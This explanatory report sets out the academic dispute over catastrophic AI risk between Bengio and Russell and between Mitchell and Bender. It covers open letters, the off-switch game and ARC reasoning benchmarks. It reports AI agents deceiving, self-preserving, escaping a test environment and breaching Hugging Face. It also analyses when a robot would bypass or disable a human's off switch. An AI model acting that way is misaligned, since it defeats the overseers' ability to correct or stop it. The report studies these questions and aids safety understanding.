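# How academic AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk: Bengio and Russell, Mitchell and Bender

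## The claim in dispute and the statements researchers signed

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether future systems could cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The argument reached a wide public in 2023, when professors and company executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and it has continued in universities since. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the best-known academics who think the danger is real and urgent. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in people and machines, and Emily Bender, a linguist, reject that view for different reasons.

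People on all sides use the main terms loosely. In this report, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control over society. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. If someone used AI to start a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, that would be catastrophic but probably not existential. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

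Today's AI systems are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. Chatbots run on them, and so do most agents, which take actions over many steps to reach a goal rather than only answering questions. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It requires no malice and can be trivial, as when a programming agent rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes. The worry about catastrophe is that misalignment in a much more capable system could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Critics of that worry often contrast it with present harms, the damage that AI already does through discrimination, surveillance, labor exploitation and false information.

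### Four researchers and four questions

Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. He took up catastrophic risk as a public cause only in 2023, after changing his mind.

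Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* set out the problem of controlling AI before most people had heard of language models.

Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. She studies abstraction and analogy, the ability to carry an idea from one situation to another, and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) for general readers.

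Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. She became known outside linguistics for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper with Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of ever-larger language models. According to TIME, Bender does not consider herself an AI researcher, which makes it harder to say whose opinions count as the field's.

The four part ways on these questions:

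1. Can people build AI far more capable than today's soon?
2. Would such AI act against human interests?
3. Could people stop it if it did?
4. Should this danger take priority over present harms?

A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. An engineer may expect superintelligence within ten years and also expect people to keep it in check, as they do other dangerous machinery. Someone else may doubt that anyone will build it for decades and still want governments to prepare now, because preparing could take just as long. The fourth question differs from the others because it is partly about values, and no experiment on a language model will settle that part. Two colleagues could agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in fifty and still disagree about whether that risk matters more than a faulty face-recognition system that gets people arrested today.

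### What the statements asked for

Most public discussion ignores these distinctions and judges researchers' positions by which statements they signed. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) started this practice. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not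 call for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on sale.

Signers therefore endorsed a specific, temporary demand, but it is harder to tell what else they endorsed. The letter never uses the word "extinction". Its question about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" appears in the same paragraph as questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and its reference list includes both Russell's *Human Compatible* and Bender's parrots paper. Someone worried only about present harms could find a line to agree with.

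The Decoder named Bengio and Russell among the signers, along with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. Mitchell declined to sign. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, posted in the days after the letter appeared, she agreed that research should aim at safer and more transparent systems, but wrote that the "mix of reasonableness and breathless hype" was too much for her. Bender did not sign either, and she and her co-authors on the parrots paper responded with a critical statement.

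The number of academics who signed is uncertain. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, with no breakdown by profession. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the total at more than 50,000 within two months, and reports that the institute had gathered hundreds of signatures from leading researchers and industry figures before publication. Hundreds of academics is a fair guess, but these sources don't support a more exact figure.

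The *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The full statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It is blunter than the pause letter about the danger but much vaguer about the remedy. It gives no probability, date or policy, so a person who puts the risk at one percent can sign it as honestly as a person who puts it at fifty.

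Bengio and Russell signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build AI systems. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signers on the day of release. The center kept adding names, and its list includes well over 200 professors but neither Mitchell nor Bender. Of the first 50 people on the statement's page, 21 are professors, including a climate scientist and a constitutional lawyer. Philosophers, physicists, physicians and a professor of art appear further down. The center sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the first group includes both professors and company staff, so it does not isolate academic opinion.

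*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the most academic of the four documents. It first circulated as a preprint, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, who also won a Turing Award for deep learning, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but not Mitchell or Bender. At least 20 of the 25 held university posts. The paper argues that safety research and regulation both lag behind what AI systems can do, and it proposes a program for each. Co-authorship commits a person to far more than a signature does, because co-authors can change the draft and must answer for its argument, while signers can only accept or reject a finished text. The paper is good evidence of what these 25 people think, but they are not a representative sample of any larger group, because they chose to write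 together.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the last of the four, came out on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

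That demand is stronger than either 2023 text in one respect, since it names something nobody should build and sets no end date. It may be weaker in the near term, because a researcher who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off could sign without giving up any current project.

The statement's signers disagree about what it means. In the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The institute took the second reading when it titled its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Russell's reading is defensible because the prohibition would lapse once developers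 met the conditions. But nobody has said who would certify a scientific consensus or measure public support, and until someone does, the prohibition would differ little in practice from an unconditional ban.

Bengio and Russell both signed the letter. The institute's announcements mention neither Mitchell nor Bender, but Bender seems to disapprove of it. In *Drag It All To Hell*, an episode of their podcast recorded five days after the letter's release, Bender and Hanna (2025) included it in their list of "Fresh AI Hell", between an item on eugenics and one on book endorsements written by a language model.

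BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signers early on. The statement's own page now shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's general list of letters shows 134,015 for the same statement. Neither page counts academics separately. Academics must be a small fraction, since anyone may sign, and the signers the institute advertised most heavily include Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

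### How much a signature shows

Lists like these invite people to treat them as a headcount of the profession, and they are a poor one. The plainest trouble is that they record only one answer. The one-sentence statement says that it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take severe risks seriously, and the 2025 statement uses the same phrase about those who oppose a rush to superintelligence. That is a legitimate aim. But signers choose themselves, and neither page has a place to register disagreement. The Future of Life Institute approached researchers before it published the pause letter, and no one outside knows how many said no or never replied. Two hundred professors' names are compatible with a field in which nearly everyone agrees and with one in which hardly anyone does. Checking the signatures doesn't help with this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement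 Press Release* explains that staff confirmed signers by email or personal contact, which establishes that the names are real and nothing about the names that are missing. (Surveys at least record how many people received the question.)

People also sign for different reasons. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the first hundred signers of the pause letter whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly all the early signers with MIT ties. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 of them conversations. Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They wanted to give cautious companies cover, push regulators to act, or get the public to pay attention. One admitted to not having read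 the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

The proportions deserve little weight because the sample is small and people with reservations may have been more likely to answer the emails. But the individual cases reveal views that nobody could have inferred from the list of signatories. By their own accounts, Mitchell, who refused to sign the pause letter, agreed with more of it than Vardi, who signed. Vardi also signed the one-sentence extinction statement, as did at least three other contributors to the study, so doubts about the letter evidently did not imply indifference to the larger risk.

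Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter in March 2023, so a count of academics alarmed about AI would have included him. He did not sign the extinction statement two months later. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), an interview from that June, he asked of the executives who had signed the statement, "why are you working on this at all?" His signature on the pause letter was not evidence that he expected extinction, although readers could easily have taken it that way.

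By the summer of 2026, company staff were signing letters too. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026) replied within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

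Marcus accepts that many people inside the companies sincerely believe this, and cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He doubts that their technical skill gives them any special insight into how the wider world works, including wars. He gives a qualified yes to the first of the four questions, since he thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually but has not yet. His answer to the second is no for now, because he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or "anytime soon". His main objection is that even if a system were superintelligent, wanted power and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last human, and he says he has never seen anyone do so with care. This objection to the extinction claim has much less force against catastrophic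 risk in the wider sense, which requires neither total annihilation nor a 2030 deadline. Marcus himself insists that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

He also thinks a decade of doom talk has backfired, because each new warning persuades investors that the technology is powerful and brings the leading companies more money. He lists the pause letter, which he had signed, as one example of the doomsayers' talent for publicity.

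## The case for concern: Russell and Bengio

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues why a machine that nobody designed to be hostile would come into conflict with people. That question comes before the one Marcus asks, which is how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. Bengio's case, made four years later, draws on Russell's answer.

### Why a useful machine might resist correction

Engineers usually build AI by choosing an objective, such as winning at chess or reaching the airport, and then making a machine that finds actions to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. It produces machines that are intelligent in the sense that their actions tend to achieve their own objectives. Russell (2019) wrote in slides for a talk that people need machines whose actions tend to achieve *our* objectives. The standard model produces such machines only if engineers specify our objectives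 correctly.

Russell thinks nobody can fully specify what people want a machine to do. A car instructed only to reach the airport as fast as possible could endanger pedestrians and frighten its passenger. An engineer can add a rule about pedestrians, but people care about many other things, and they think of many of these only when something threatens them. Russell's favorite illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes Russell as saying that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who specify their preferences imperfectly.

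A badly chosen objective would matter little if people could always notice the mistake and fix it. But a machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, so a good plan for achieving it will often include staying on. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He argues that a machine can resist the off switch even if nobody programs it to value its own survival, because survival is useful for almost any goal, as are money and computing power. Some AI researchers had claimed that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to value survival. According to AI and Faith, a group that reviewed the book, Russell concludes that the standard model works only when the objective is complete and correct or people can easily reset the machine, and that neither will hold as AI grows more powerful.

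The argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed AI researchers about that date and concluded that few of them saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They argued that a distant danger can still deserve work now, and gave climate change as the example. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a good warning against confident denials, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

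The argument depends on machines pursuing objectives hard in settings where they are able to resist being switched off. A chess program cannot resist, because it can only move pieces. Language models don't fit this description neatly either, because no engineer writes down a single objective for them. Both Russell and Bengio have since had to explain why the argument still applies to language models.

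### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the book's three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

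The uncertainty is supposed to provide most of the safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a small mathematical model to show how. A robot is considering an action, and a human can press its off switch. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

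Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that the human knows the action's true value and never makes a mistake.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

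Waiting scores 4 points higher, which is the average loss that the human's veto prevents (a 20% chance of losing 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This is because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is likely to be good. Such a robot would still protect itself against lightning, which strikes at random, but it would leave the human's switch alone, because a human pressing it means the action was probably a mistake.

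But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p, or 8 − 12p. That beats the 4 points from acting at once only while p is below 1/3. Above that, the robot serves the human better by ignoring the human. This is sometimes the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

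A robot that is certain of the action's value, as in the standard model, gains nothing by deferring to the human, and it does worse if the human has any chance p of making a mistake. If it is certain the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − p) by waiting. If it is certain the action is worth −20, it gets 0 by switching itself off and −20p by waiting.

The argument depends on the robot's starting beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose the robot in the example starts out 99% confident that the action is good, when the true figure is still 80%. It calculates that acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1p, where p is the human's error rate, so it bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time would have raised the true average from 4 to 7.4. Instead, one time in five, the robot does something harmful without consulting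 a person who would almost certainly have stopped it. Ryan Carey raised this kind of objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), named after the theory of cooperative learning on which the game is based. The objection is serious because a designer who could guarantee sensible starting beliefs about human values would already have solved much of the original problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes useless, and that this problem worsens as the robot has more actions to choose among. They also point out that in their model, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only through the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), works out the robot's choice for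 any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's specific assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

The game proves that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, which the standard model does not provide. But it covers only one decision by one robot facing one person. It is much harder to work out how to give a large language model the right uncertainty about what billions of people want.

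### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio was already concerned about AI's harms before 2023 and had helped draft two early sets of ethical principles, the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI and the Asilomar AI Principles. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled realizing with ChatGPT that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated, and that what he was playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. Testifying to the US Senate in July 2023, Bengio said that researchers like him had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could arrive within years or decades. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4, and he had signed both of that year's statements.

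Since then, Bengio has based his argument less on a forecast than on uncertainty. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that disagreement among experts shows, at a minimum, that they are very uncertain, and that with stakes this high, uncertainty is reason enough to step up research into the risks. He also thinks psychology explains part of the disagreement, since researchers like him find it hard to accept that work they saw as beneficial could do severe harm. That may well be true, but motives are a poor guide to who is right, because people who have staked their reputations on a warning also have trouble letting go of it.

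In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back from an action that might do extreme harm when they can't estimate how likely the harm is. They cite two precedents: research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and proposals to cool the planet by engineering the climate.

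An obvious objection is that this argument applies to too many possible disasters. The paper says that researchers have described ways in which people could permanently lose control of AI agents, and that no one has proved these scenarios impossible. But no one can prove most imaginable disasters impossible, and a society that avoided everything that might cause one would do very little. Bengio's best answer is that Russell has described a mechanism for this disaster, and that AI systems in experiments have deceived people or acted to preserve themselves. That makes it much more than a bare possibility. The principle also makes a stronger case for some measures than for others. More research and outside testing would cost little even if the risk turns out to be tiny, but halting work on AI agents would mean giving up large benefits, and justifying that requires at least a rough idea of the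 odds.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

Russell proposes machines that act on people's behalf while remaining uncertain about what people want. Bengio and his colleagues instead propose separating intelligence from action altogether with Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

A Scientist AI would differ from a language model first in how it treats text. If an online post claims that some pill cures colds, a language model learns to produce posts like it. A Scientist AI would look for the best explanation for the post, such as that the pill works, the writer is mistaken, or the writer sells the pill. One component, the world model, generates theories that could account for the data. A second component weighs those theories to answer questions and gives its answers as probabilities.

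The designers worry most that the system could still develop goals. An election forecast can change the election, so a system rewarded when its forecasts come true might learn to make them come true. The proposal therefore keeps the training objective independent of what happens in the world after an answer. It also lets users ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

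Bengio and his colleagues foresee scientists using the Scientist AI in research, and developers using it to build superintelligence more safely. Its most immediate use is as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block it if that probability exceeds a limit that people have set.

The main doubt is whether a powerful predictor can stay harmless. Anyone could ask it which action would most likely produce a given result, carry out the answer and ask again. A few lines of code could automate that loop, creating an agent that pursues the user's goals rather than its own. The predictor must also understand scheming well enough to predict what schemers will do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper from Bengio's organization, argues that honestly predicting how a deceptive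 agent will behave is different from making predictions in order to influence events. The distinction is sound, but only experiments can show whether a large neural network would learn to do the first without the second, and the 2025 paper is a research plan rather than a report on a working system. Another problem is commercial, because companies are racing to build agents for their ability to act.

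Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. He explained that today's leading models show growing signs of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" (Fortune, 2025). On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany jointly awarded the nonprofit 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

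### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke into outside computer systems without authorization. In the most prominent case, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 11 September, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which traces the behavior to the two stages of the agents' training.

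In the first stage, a model learns to imitate human writing. People pursue goals, including self-preservation and control over their circumstances, and their writing reflects this, so the model picks up those patterns along with grammar and facts. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which makes behavior that scores well more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning, teach the model to complete tasks with software tools, and make its behavior acceptable to human raters. Training on their ratings can reward flattery, because raters often prefer what they like hearing to what is true. All of this training favors systems that search for actions that achieve goals, and staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal. Agents cooperate for the same reason when their goals overlap.

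When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and he makes no claim about consciousness. He also presents the causes as hypotheses. They fit the incidents well, but fitting events after the fact is easier than predicting them. The account does make one testable prediction, that such behavior could grow more severe as AI becomes more capable unless companies change how they train it.

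Russell now makes a similar point about imitation. At a conference in New Delhi in November 2026, he said that AI which learns from people is picking up their survival instinct, and that this would give it a reason to act pre-emptively against people if it faced a general threat, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). This adds to his earlier argument. The off-switch paper explicitly argued that machines would resist shutdown without any built-in instinct, purely because a goal requires it. The imitation argument fits language models better, since they can copy human habits without having a single written objective. Developers might train an imitated habit away or filter it out of the data, but the incentive that comes from pursuing a goal would remain and need a different remedy.

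### What they want governments to do

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for licensing of the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a shared system for reporting incidents. To those who suspect that companies exaggerate the danger as marketing, he replied that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behavior. He was still warning of danger in a November interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

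Russell also wants developers to prove safety first, and has tried to quantify the acceptable risk. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he notes that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. For extinction they might accept one in 100 million, yet some company heads put the risk from AI nearer one in ten, which is ten million times higher. The one-in-ten figure is an executive's guess, though, whereas engineers can calculate the risk for a reactor. Russell concedes part of the difficulty in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), saying that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an airplane but hard to define for AI.

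In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because he thinks it leads people to aim for machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow development, and called instead for mandatory government certification before release.

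Certifying a system at release would be too late to prevent some dangers, since an agent can escape while its makers are still testing it. At the UN, Bengio demanded that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. Russell raises a separate problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He warned in November that within a year these could be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Because no one can recall software once it has spread, he suggested building a permanent security lock into the chips that run it.

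Russell's expected timeline has changed a good deal since he answered "more than 25 years". Gardels (2026), in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes him on two thresholds. One is when AI can achieve its objectives regardless of what people want. The other comes earlier, when the time left before that point becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell says most people he talks to think we have already passed the earlier one. This is an informal report about people he knows, and nobody can measure either length of time, so it shows little beyond how worried his circle is.

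Russell and Bengio differ most over the AI companies. Forster (2026) reported in *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that Russell had accused the companies' chief executives in February 2026 of an arms race that could wipe out humanity. But Russell also sees them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everyone stop but would lose the company by stopping alone. He told NDTV that several had privately said they wished they could stop, and that one thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would force governments to regulate. Bengio is less sympathetic to the executives' position. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Security Council, and he thinks companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. Because he doesn't expect them to, he, like Russell, asks governments to step in.

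## The case against: Mitchell and Bender

Mitchell and Bender both think that Bengio and Russell overestimate AI, but for different reasons. Mitchell, an AI researcher who finds the technology fascinating, doubts that anyone understands intelligence well enough to forecast a superintelligence. Bender objects to the idea of "artificial intelligence" itself, which she thinks makes corporate software look like an independent being.

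### Four fallacies

When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. The field had promised too much and lost its funding, for the second time in about twenty years. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that researchers keep repeating this cycle because they hold four mistaken beliefs:

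1. Success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.
2. What people find hard, machines will find hard too. In fact computers mastered chess long before they could get down a crowded sidewalk.
3. Words like "learn", "understand" and "goal" mean the same for programs as for people. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that a programmer who has named a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.
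4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body, emotions or a social life.

Some points on Mitchell's list have held up better than others. Her first point fitted programs that each did one thing, but a single language model now does thousands. In a summer 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she says she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get this far. She also says she no longer knows how to talk about transferring a skill to a new field when a model has trained on everything.

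The second point has held up better. The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, brings up an old Paul Erdős geometry problem that AI had recently solved. Mitchell calls the solution creative, but adds that pure mathematics is the kind of thing that is hard for people and easier for machines. She wonders whether such results will lead to success in other fields or, like Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, will not.

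Mitchell now takes a milder position on the fourth fallacy. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she is "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, but that a body certainly makes learning more efficient. The change matters because she had cited this fallacy in arguing against Russell.

### Could a superintelligence miss the point?

Russell imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of all the people. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) replied that such a machine makes no sense. To defeat humanity, it would need to outdo people at nearly everything, including social skills, yet lack the common sense to see that people who want less carbon dioxide in the air don't want to die. Mitchell argues that human intelligence is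 bound up with emotions, values and social judgment, and she doubts that anyone can build the intelligence without the rest.

Russell and Mitchell debated this on a podcast in February 2021. The motion, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), was that the pursuit of "true AI" is among the gravest existential risks people face today. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that burned up the universe's energy to complete a simple task would not deserve to be called a "superhuman intelligence". Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue helpful or harmful goals, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality of intelligence and goals.

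Russell's answer works because knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. A con artist has to understand a victim's wishes very well. The climate machine could likewise know that people would object to its plan and give their objection no weight, because its objective covers only carbon dioxide. Common sense would even help it foresee that they would try to switch it off.

That refutes the claim that such a machine is impossible by definition, but not Mitchell's more modest claim that machines which acquire common sense will in practice acquire human values too. She admitted in 2019 that she couldn't prove this. But she predicted that a general AI's objectives would grow out of human culture rather than be something engineers "insert", and language models fit that description much better than they fit Russell's climate machine. In explaining the 2026 incidents, Bengio starts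 from the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion, because models also pick up self-preservation from human writing.

Mitchell also wrote in 2019 that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". That forecast looks much too confident now. In the summer interview she said her son, who is getting a doctorate in machine learning, is nervous that AI will take over research in the field and start improving itself. When asked whether she would choose the same career today, she said she would be worried.

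### Right answers by other rules

Much of Mitchell's experimental work uses puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell made a simpler set, with each puzzle built around one idea such as "inside and outside". In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), they wrote that ARC needs a flexibility that AI had not yet achieved. Later that year, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell still found a "large gap" between people and the best models.

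By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, and Mitchell's group began to study how the models got their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 of these puzzles and had them state the rule and draw the answer. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to pick out the rarest values, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right color.

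| Solver | Puzzles answered correctly | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models in it saw the grids as numbers and could run Python code, while people saw pictures, which have no code numbers to mislead them. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules mentioned objects and shapes far more often than the models' rules did. Still, the real difference may be smaller than 27% for o3 against 7% for people.

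A test score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. When the models were given pictures, the pattern reversed. With Python, o3 drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge new examples, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backward from an answer to a starting grid. The models scored 63% to 89% on the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

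Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The researchers checked for this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in every form. Five different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for one kind of test given five times. Varying the tests therefore reveals some additional failures, but much of the problem is ordinary unreliability. Most of the models also ran at low effort, and nobody gave the five tests to a comparison group of people.

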